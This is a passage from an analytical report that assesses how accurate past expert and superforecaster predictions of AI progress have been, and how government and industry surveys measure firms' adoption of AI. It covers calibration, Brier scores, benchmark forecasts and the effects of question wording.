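| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

The difference between the columns may not be due to AI alone. A world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways too, for instance by being richer and more stable, and panellists may have taken that into account. The forecasts also don't show what a government should do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional questions because they could show how a decision would change the outcome. That only works if the condition is something a decision-maker can choose, such as a law or an investment, and nobody can simply choose slow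 or rapid progress.

### Small groups, drop-out and practice

Close questioning is expensive, so panels are small. If LEAP's 76 industry staff and 68 economists were random samples, the share answering yes to a yes/no question could differ between the two groups by up to 16 percentage points through chance alone. Murphy and colleagues compared pairs of expert groups and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. They concluded that the groups predict similar futures, but acknowledge that the comparisons have limited statistical power. The result rules out a huge divide between economists and AI companies' staff, but the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate one.

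The larger differences are more reliable. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of sales from newly approved drugs by 2040, while experts expected 25%. Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts in most, but not all, cases where the two groups differed.

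Panels also lose members. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, and by another 4% before the third. The 264 people in the wave 8 comparison are about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters who took part in the first three waves. Comparing only people who answered both times prevents departures from creating a false trend, but the result then describes only those who stayed. If experts who find AI less exciting drop out sooner, the panel will gradually become less like the people it was meant to represent.

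Those who stay may change because they are on the panel. Every month they read background material on AI and write down the reasons for their forecasts. They can compare their forecasts with everyone else's, and as questions resolve they will see their own scores. This should make them better forecasters but less typical of experts who never joined, and it may make their opinions more alike. The public sample was also questioned repeatedly, and its average on Silver's scale barely moved, which is some evidence that repeated questioning doesn't raise forecasts by itself. A better test would be to recruit new experts for a wave that repeats earlier questions and compare their first answers with the veterans' answers in that wave.

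## How past forecasts compare with what happened

A single outcome can't show that a probability was wrong. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sound, because one in ten such events should happen. Many forecasts together provide better evidence. If someone gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each and five happen, the forecasts were almost certainly too low, because with true chances of 10%, five or more of the ten would happen only about once in 600 tries.

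However, AI milestones are usually related. One new model can pass several tests in the same week, so ten milestones that all arrive early are weaker evidence about forecast accuracy than ten independent ones would be.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a place where it rains on 20% of days, someone who says "20%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

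The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

over all the forecasts, where *p* is the probability given and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that doesn't. The two errors are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, so the score is 0.065. If the second event had happened too, its error would have been 0.7² = 0.49 and the score 0.265.

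Lower Brier scores are better. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25, and random guesses average 0.33. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%, so forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Some events are harder to predict than others, so a score is most informative when compared with scores for other forecasts of the same events.

### The milestones of 2016

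The first ESPAI survey, in 2016, asked researchers when 32 narrow tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could achieve them within a year if it chose to. Patrick Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers six and a half years later. He allowed a year for a lab to do the work, so he scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. His table of forecasts and verdicts gives these totals:

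| Experts' forecast for the first 5.5 years | Tasks | Achieved by February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

Levermore estimated that the experts expected about nine successes, and he counted ten, which is good calibration for such a small set. One version of his analysis gives a Brier score of 0.21 and another gives 0.19. Applying his stated method to his table gives 0.21. In both versions, the score would have been clearly worse if the experts had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long or to happen 1.5 times as fast.

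So the researchers judged the overall pace well but were worse at predicting which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. This is partly because Levermore rounded most forecasts between 10% and 50% down to 10%. He also shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random and got a much worse score, 0.31, which he took as a sign that the experts knew something about the order. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles of his table is about 0.27, which suggests their skill was more modest.

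The score also depends on who judges whether a task has been achieved. Levermore ruled that in February 2023, over two months after the release of ChatGPT, AI could not yet write a high-school history essay that would get high marks, or translate as well as an untrained bilingual person. Another judge might well have disagreed. Counting both tasks as achieved would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Levermore acknowledged this uncertainty and put the number of successes anywhere from 7 to 15.

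### Superforecasters were slower to expect progress

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published accuracy results for its 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, in which 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the date of its first gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

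| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If they were so closely linked that they nearly always happened together, the chance could be as high as 2.3% by the superforecasters' forecasts and 8.6% by the experts'. Both groups were too cautious about AI, and the superforecasters more so, but four linked questions are too little evidence to tell by how much.

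A smaller, earlier experiment had a similar result. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that both AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores that were too low. The experts improved in the second year, while the superforecasters kept underestimating. The best-calibrated predictions were Steinhardt's own and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

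On some other questions in the tournament, forecasters overestimated technological progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

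Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. The typical individual didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute says this was partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy greatly, but even the median didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

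### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

The website AI Digest ran a survey around the start of 2025 on what AI would achieve by the end of that year. It recruited most of its 421 forecasters through its newsletter and social media. They were mostly early in their careers and expected fast progress. Half of them thought HLMI would arrive by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI, a research group that helped to analyse the survey, reports these results:

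| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
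| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Epoch AI calls the benchmark forecasts mostly right, which is fair for the group as a whole, though only two of the five were really close. Some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest their models were dangerous.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Part of the problem was that the starting figure in the survey was outdated; the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters also expected revenue to only double or triple, when it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given a forecast of just $19.2 billion. The same forecasters expected the public to become much more worried about technology than it did.

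The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings went up, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% to every question. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy.

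A 2026 edition closed to new forecasts on 25 January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. It asks about progress over the whole year, so final scores won't be available until the year ends.

### A forecast for 2030 overtaken in weeks

In mid-2025, LEAP's experts also forecast the FrontierMath score for the end of that year, and Murphy and colleagues report a median of 31%. The actual score of 40.7% was well above this but not very surprising, because the typical expert had given a 25% chance to a score over 41.3%. AI Digest's forecasters came closer, even though they made their forecasts several months earlier. One likely reason is that many of them had seen a starting score of 24%, from OpenAI's newly announced o3 model, while LEAP's panellists saw a measured score of 19%.

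LEAP's panellists made less accurate forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%.

The test is too small to be good evidence of four years of progress in a few weeks. A reader pointed out in a comment that it had only 15 problems, so each was worth nearly seven points and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The previous leaders had solved one each, three different problems in all. The experts' forecast was still clearly too low, because the question asks for the highest score, which is now at least 33%. But their forecast of 14% meant about two problems, and a difference of three problems is a poor measure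 of how far AI had come.

### Does the Riemann hypothesis count?

One comparison involves the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) notes that the proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

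ESPAI 2023 asked when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues found that the date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance was later than 2047, the equivalent date for HLMI. This makes little sense, since HLMI means doing every task better than people, including proving theorems. If the Riemann proof counts, the forecast was more than 20 years too late.

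Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not count under a literal reading, because Claude had human input. Alpöge guided the approach, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A result from September 2026 fits the wording on human input better. About ten thousand AI agents at OpenAI worked for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. But as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains, most people understand the prize problem to mean the version with no outside force, and OpenAI has said it won't claim the prize. The work would have cost an outside customer about $22 million, according to an estimate cited in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), but the expense doesn't matter here because ESPAI asked what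 the best-resourced labs could do.

ESPAI's milestone could be met without solving a Millennium problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two with no human help, and the other systems solved none. Together, these results make it hard to argue that the milestone is still decades away, even if people dispute which one met it first.

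Another ESPAI milestone is further from being met than the headlines suggest. It requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and to come up with the theorems itself. Each problem in the Erdős test was important enough for a paper in a high-level journal, but AI succeeded in only two of 68 attempts, which isn't routine, and Erdős had already posed the questions. In 2023, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of being able to write a bestselling novel within ten years, but they expected the theorem milestone to take longer. The theorem forecast now looks too late. The novel forecast is hard to check because the milestone is a book "good enough" to reach the New York Times list, and nobody can be sure a book is that good without selling it.

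LEAP's question was easier in one way, because humans could take part. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey from August and September 2025, in which the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A solution counts only if the Clay institute credibly reports that it was "found by AI or humans who testify to substantial AI assistance", and most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

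The dispute is about what Clay must do for a proof to count. Clay considers a problem solved only after the proof has been published in a suitable outlet, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. For this reason, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also worked on LEAP, gave only a 2% chance for 2027 but 40% for 2030 in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On his reading, a proof released in November 2026 can't count until late 2028. But LEAP's written rule requires only a credible report from Clay, which could come before any prize.

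The difference greatly affects the scores. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", the median expert's 10% scores a nearly perfect 0.01, even though the proof appeared 13 months before the deadline. If it resolves as "yes", the same forecast scores 0.81. The panellists' reasons are more informative here than the score. Some gave low numbers because of the waiting period, and they may still be right. Others thought such problems needed a kind of creativity that current AI lacked, a view that events have refuted whatever Clay decides. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems.

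Even so, the Riemann proof alone doesn't show that 20% by 2030 was a bad forecast, because events with a 20% chance happen about one time in five. But mathematical milestones, including the Olympiad gold medal, have repeatedly arrived earlier than forecast, which suggests forecasters were too cautious.

Stricter wording gives later dates. The Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires that an AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed journal publish the result. In mid-2026, the median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035.

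### Misses that nobody remembers

Articles about AI forecasts tend to feature milestones that came early, partly because surprises are newsworthy, and rarely mention those that are late. In 2016, the median researcher gave robots an even chance of being able to fold laundry within five and a half years, and gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds within six. Levermore found in February 2023 that neither had happened. He judged that progress had been faster than expected in writing and coding but slower in games and robotics.

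For 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared across survey rounds, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016. This is poor evidence that AI progressed more slowly than the 2016 respondents expected, because the team kept every old task on the list whether or not AI had already achieved it. Respondents could therefore give a future date for something AI had already done.

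Timing also distorts the record. If an event predicted for 2030 happens in 2026, the error is visible in 2026, but if it doesn't happen until 2045, the error can't be seen until at least 2030. So among forecasts that haven't reached their dates, nearly all the visible errors are predictions that events would come later than they did. A fairer test fixes the questions and the closing date in advance and counts every result, as Levermore and AI Digest did.

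Selection also affects reports of good results. The AI Futures Project, which expects rapid progress, reports that three of its staff ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in AI Digest's 2025 survey. Those ranks are impressive, but they cover only the staff who agreed to publish their names with their forecasts.

### From next year's benchmarks to human-level AI

The AI Futures Project notes that AI Digest's forecasters were about right on benchmarks and that their median forecast for the arrival of HLMI was 2030. It says this would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for HLMI then.

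The survey's results weaken that argument. People who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly more accurate forecasts than those who expected it sooner, though Epoch AI found that the difference wasn't statistically significant. If both groups can predict next year's scores equally well, you can't use their accuracy to decide whose HLMI date to trust.

This is partly because people disagree about what benchmarks mean. Two forecasters can both expect AI to score very well on programming tests next year, while one thinks such scores mean AI is close to replacing programmers and the other thinks the tests leave out most of the job. They will give the same short-term forecasts, but their HLMI dates will be decades apart.

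The comparison also covered a narrow range of forecasts. About 90% of AI Digest's forecasters expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "late" group had dates in the 2030s. The result provides almost no evidence about people who expect HLMI in 2080, because hardly any took part.

The 2022 tournament included a much wider range of opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions and also gave a higher estimate of extinction risk from AI. Their better results are little reason to trust that estimate, because predicting a test score three years ahead takes different knowledge from predicting whether humanity will keep control of machines that don't exist yet.

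Short-term records can still reveal forecasters who consistently expect too little or too much, and Levermore thought the good overall result for 2016 was a reason to trust researchers' later dates slightly more. More evidence will come when the tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

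## Government surveys of firms

The wording of a survey question can change the measured share of firms that use AI, even though current use should be easier to measure than what researchers expect in 2047. The official American figure rose from about 10% to 17% in the autumn of 2025, mainly because the Census Bureau changed a few words in its question. The European Union's survey asks about AI in a different way, and a survey of executives put the American figure at 78%.

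### The American survey

Most questions in the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) are about sales, staffing and prices. The survey takes about nine minutes to complete, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). The firms are split into six groups, and each group gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. The bureau then draws a new sample.

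About one firm in ten replies, a lower response rate than ESPAI's 15%. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, count roughly 117,000 responding businesses over a 12-week cycle in the winter of 2025–26. Firms answer online, which may discourage those that use little technology and so raise the reported share of firms using AI. But the invitation is to a survey about business conditions, so managers' views on AI should have little effect on whether they reply.

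The U.S. Census Bureau uses only three size classes when it weights the replies. The top class is "20 or more employees", so a firm with 25 staff is in the same class as one with 25,000. Large firms are overrepresented in the replies and use AI more, but they are so few that this would raise the overall figure by only about half a percentage point, even without weighting.

Firms can answer "yes", "no" or "do not know". In late 2025, 10% to 11% chose "do not know", and the bureau keeps them in the total when it calculates the percentage that said yes. Leaving them out would have raised the rate from 18% to about 20%.

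The latest figure is 25.0%, for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, from a table of the bureau's results in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, published by the consultancy Kent Applied. A change from one fortnight to the next means little because the two figures come from different groups of firms. For example, the rate fell from 18.9% in late January 2026 to 17.5% in early February. But the group that gave 17.5% had given 17.3% when the bureau last asked it, 12 weeks earlier, so its own rate had risen slightly. Averaging six surveys in a row, which covers every group once, removes this problem.

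The survey also asks whether firms expect to use AI in the next six months. In the winter of 2025–26, 22% expected to. The share actually using AI was 20.6% in mid-June and passed 22% in August, so firms as a whole were only slightly too optimistic.

### The European survey

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey that national statistical offices carry out in 32 countries. Bick and colleagues describe the 2025 round, which covered 157,000 firms with at least ten employees. It asked whether they used any of eight technologies:

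- analysis of written language
- speech recognition
- generation of text, speech or computer code
- image recognition
- machine learning for data analysis
- automation of workflows or help with decisions
- machines that move autonomously, such as robots and drones
- generation of pictures, video or sound

A firm that ticks any of the eight technologies counts as using AI, whatever it uses them for. Follow-up questions cover seven purposes, such as marketing, production and accounting.

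In early 2025, 20% of EU firms used AI by this definition. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* gives rates from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The EU figure was about 8% in 2021 and 2023, and 13.5% in 2024. Part of the latest rise may have come from Eurostat adding the eighth technology to its list in 2025. A firm that used AI only to make pictures for its website would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and a user in 2025.

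The American and European surveys differ in almost every respect that could affect the result:

| | BTOS | Eurostat |
|---|---|---|
| Size of firm | Any with employees | At least 10 employees |
| Question | One general question with examples | List of eight technologies |
| Period | Last two weeks | Current use |
| Purpose | Production until October 2025, then any business function | Any |
| Intended respondent | Not specified | Senior decision-maker for IT |
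| Latest result | 25.0% (autumn 2026) | 20% (early 2025) |

The last row doesn't show that American firms are ahead, because the European figure is more than a year and a half older.

### A few words that nearly doubled the figure

From September 2023, BTOS asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In the survey that began on 17 November 2025, the bureau replaced this phrase with "in any of its business functions" but kept the same examples of AI. The measured rate had reached about 10% under the old wording, and the first result under the new wording was 17%.

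The bureau made the change after cognitive interviews with businesses, in which people answer a draft question and explain what they think it means. The Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025), a request for approval of a longer set of AI questions, mentions two rounds of interviews that ended in June 2025. According to Bick and colleagues, the bureau suggested that it had always meant to measure more than production, but the tests and expert feedback it cited fit a narrow reading of the old wording. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), however, seems to treat the old question as deliberately narrow, contrasting its wording with "simple tasks like drafting emails".

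Many firms probably switched from "no" to "yes" without changing anything they did. Joining the earlier results to those since November 2025 would show 70% growth in eight weeks, so analysts treat the newer answers as a separate series.

The bureau could have measured the effect of the new wording most cleanly by sending each version to a random half of the firms in the same fortnight, as ESPAI did with its question formats. BTOS gets about 20,000 replies per fortnight, so with half for each wording, the margin of error on the difference would have been about one percentage point. The bureau could then have worked out how to convert old figures into new ones for each industry and size of firm.

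A before-and-after comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in between. AI use was growing, and a government shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks just before the new wording began. However, the old series had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. At that pace, eight weeks of growth would account for about 0.6 points of the seven-point jump.

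When the wording changed, the questionnaire also gained a supplement of extra AI questions, which ran for the first 12 weeks. The introduction to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* questionnaire (2025) told firms that the survey included questions about AI and would take about 20 minutes. This could have attracted firms that use AI and put off the rest. If so, the rate should have dropped when the supplement ended in February 2026. Instead, it rose from 17.3% to 17.5% and from 17.2% to 18.2% in the first two groups to get the shorter questionnaire, so nearly all of the earlier jump came from the wording.

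The old series had already misled people. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used it to argue that demand for AI looked "surprisingly flimsy", and estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by one percentage point to 11%. But the 11% was the share who worked for firms that told BTOS they used AI in production, whether or not they used it themselves. It also left out AI use in marketing, accounting and other areas that the new question would soon include.

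Large firms' AI use then rose quickly under the new wording. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated six-survey averages for firms with at least 250 employees, which rose from about 30% in early 2026 to 40.7% in October. This suggests the earlier dip was either noise or a pause.

The bureau changed the question again on 19 October 2026, following an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison, a software developer, found the wording absurd but hoped firms would understand it. The bureau also replaced technical examples such as "machine learning" with everyday uses such as marketing and customer service. The strange name might reduce the number of firms that say yes, and the clearer examples might increase it. Nobody can separate the two effects without randomly assigning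 firms different versions of the question.

Together, the changes seem to have made little difference. The overall rate went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%. The rates in the two groups that got the new version had risen by 2.4 and 2.6 points since the bureau last asked them, close to the recent rate of growth.

### Why the new question gave 17% instead of 34%

The St. Louis Fed used the European survey to estimate what share of American firms would report using AI if they were asked about any use, not just use in production. Among European firms that use AI, only 21% use it in production, while 35% use it in marketing and sales. Across countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average about five times the share using it in production. In early 2025, 7% of American firms reported using AI in production, so the European ratio implied that about 34% used it for some purpose.

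The new question produced half that figure. The real discrepancy is larger, because the figure from the old question had reached 10% by October 2025, and the same calculation using 10% gives 45%.

Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but this probably explains little of the gap, because Bick and colleagues found a similar one when they left those firms out of the American data too. In October 2026, the AI adoption rate was 23.3% among American firms with one to four employees, close to the 22.1% among those with 10 to 19.

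Another explanation is that a list of technologies reminds people of AI they use. An office manager may not think of speech-to-text software as AI until it appears on the list. The first BTOS supplement, in the winter of 2023–24, listed 18 technologies and found more AI use than the standard question did. But it also asked about the previous six months instead of two weeks, which would have raised the rate by itself.

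The American respondents may also know less, since Eurostat asks for someone in charge of IT and BTOS accepts anyone. Even if every firm that answered "do not know" used AI, the American rate would have been only about 28%. Respondents' lack of knowledge could explain the whole gap to 34% only if some firms that answered "no" were also wrong.

The estimate of 34% may be too high. It assumes that "production" meant the same thing in both surveys, but the European survey listed production as one of seven purposes, with examples such as drones and predictive maintenance. An accounting firm that used AI on its clients' books could tick "accounting" and leave "production" blank. The old American question did not offer that choice, so the same firm might reasonably have said it used AI in producing a service. In that case, the American 7% already included uses that the European production figure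 left out, and multiplying it by five counts them again.

Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, support this explanation. When the wording changed, the measured rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but only 47% in professional services, such as law and consulting. Manufacturers can easily tell production from office work, but much of a law firm's office work is the service it sells. The evidence is indirect, and a better test would be to give Eurostat's list to a random half of the BTOS sample.

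### Counting firms and counting staff

Suppose an economy has 900 small firms with 5 employees each and 100 large firms with 500 employees each, and that 15% of the small firms and 40% of the large firms use AI.

| | Small firms | Large firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Firms that use AI | 135 | 40 | 175 |
| Staff | 4,500 | 50,000 | 54,500 |
| Staff in firms that use AI | 675 | 20,000 | 20,675 |

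Of the 1,000 firms, 175 use AI, or 17.5%. Those firms employ 20,675 of the 54,500 staff, or 38%. The first percentage gives every firm equal weight, while the second is employment-weighted, meaning each firm counts in proportion to its staff. Neither measures how many people use AI. If a quarter of the staff in each AI-using firm used it, 9.5% of all workers would be using AI.

Jobs in the real American economy are similarly concentrated in large firms. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide only 27% of jobs, while the 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees provide 56%. The choice of weighting already mattered before ChatGPT. McElheran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AI Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6% of firms in a 2018 survey used AI, but that those firms employed just over 18% of workers.

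*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms in BTOS, employing 32% of staff, were using AI in the winter of 2025–26. The supplement also asked whether employees had used AI for any work task in the past six months, and 23% of firms, employing 41% of staff, said yes. Some of these firms evidently didn't count an employee's use of a chatbot as use by the business. Others may have used AI earlier in the six months but not in the last two weeks.

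In early 2025, 7% of firms and 35% to 40% of workers reported using AI. Counting AI use for every purpose and weighting firms by employment closes much of that gap.

But some of the gap is probably real. If firms where employees use AI have 41% of all staff, then at most 41% of staff can be AI users, and only if everyone in those firms uses it. In November 2025, 41% of American workers told Bick and colleagues that they used generative AI for their jobs. Since many people in AI-using firms surely don't use it, at least one of the surveys must be wrong. Worker surveys include government employees and the self-employed, whom BTOS leaves out, but these groups would need extremely high rates of use to explain the difference.

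Some managers may not know that their staff use AI. Allen doubts that this still matters much, because executives in another survey report very high rates of AI use. Worker surveys could also overstate use, since they rely on people who volunteer for online panels.

### The executives' 78%

The very high rates come from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted with the help of central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. The American part, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, had 1,032 responses and an employment-weighted rate of 78%.

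Allen attributes the gap between this 78% and the 18% from BTOS mainly to weighting and to the mix of firms in each sample. Firms with at least 250 employees made up 27% of the executive sample but only 2% of BTOS responses. The bureau's economists later published an employment-weighted rate of 32%, which doesn't support Allen's explanation. Weighting accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points, and the other 46 need a different explanation.

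The executive survey's unweighted results suggest the same thing. Of the American firms in the sample, 69.4% used AI. If firms of each size in that sample had used AI at the rates BTOS found in October 2026, the overall share would have been about 30%.

Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives know best what happens in their firms. Bick and colleagues find this unconvincing because the executive survey gives 65% for Germany and Eurostat gives 26%, even though Eurostat also asks for a well-informed respondent and uses a similar list of technologies. Weighting accounts for some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

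Bick and colleagues suggest that question order may matter. The executives reported how much they used AI themselves before they answered for their firms. A chief executive who has just reported using a chatbot for an hour a week may find it odd to say that the company doesn't use AI. Executives may also want to look modern, as Allen notes. Asking a random half of them about the firm first would test the effect of question order fairly cheaply.

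Unlike the bureau's figures, the executives' figures are compatible with the worker survey, in which 41% of workers were users. In the American executive survey, firms that used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, employed 54% of staff, so 41% of workers could be users even if some people in those firms were not. If the worker survey is about right, the share of Americans who work for a firm with some AI use is above 41%. It could be as high as 78%, but the sample and the order of the questions both suggest it is lower.

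Payment records analyzed in the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also give a high figure. More than half of the businesses in them were paying for AI in September 2026, but those businesses are not a random sample either.

### What "uses AI" leaves out

A firm counts as an AI user whether one employee tries a chatbot once or software handles every customer's order. Most firms seem closer to the first case. In the BTOS supplement, 57% of AI-using firms used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions, most often sales and marketing. Over two-thirds of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was just 1.5 hours.

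Adoption rates also say nothing about results. About 90% of the executives reported that AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The two BTOS supplements found much the same for employment. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, compares them:

| Effect of AI on the firm's employment in the last six months | Winter 2023–24 | Winter 2025–26 |
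|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

The 2025–26 questionnaire skipped this question for firms that reported no AI use, so 2.0% is roughly a share of AI-using firms, not of all firms. It also doesn't measure how many jobs AI has affected, because a firm that cut one job and a firm that cut 5,000 each count as one decrease, and a firm that left vacancies unfilled might reasonably answer "no change".

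Executives expected larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% and cutting employment by 0.7% on average. American employees answered the same questions and expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

Some surveys use a broader definition and also measure how serious the use is. In a European Commission survey of small and medium-sized firms, 42% used AI or "algorithmic management" (software that helps organise work or supervise staff). The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that most of these firms called their use limited and experimental. In Britain, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the percentage of staff who use AI, how often firms use it and what they spend.

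Such questions will matter more as adoption rises. A firm that goes from one AI user to 1,000 answers "yes" both times, so the adoption rate doesn't change.

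## Consultancy and industry surveys of executives

In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey reported that 89% of respondents to its yearly AI survey worked for organisations that regularly use AI. The latest official figure for American firms is 25%. Like many companies that survey executives about AI, McKinsey also sells advice about it, but this commercial interest is only one of several possible reasons for the difference.

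### Who answers McKinsey's survey

Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, describe their method in three sentences on the last page. The online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and got 1,719 responses from 97 countries. Thirty-six percent of respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of global GDP to adjust for differences in response rates.

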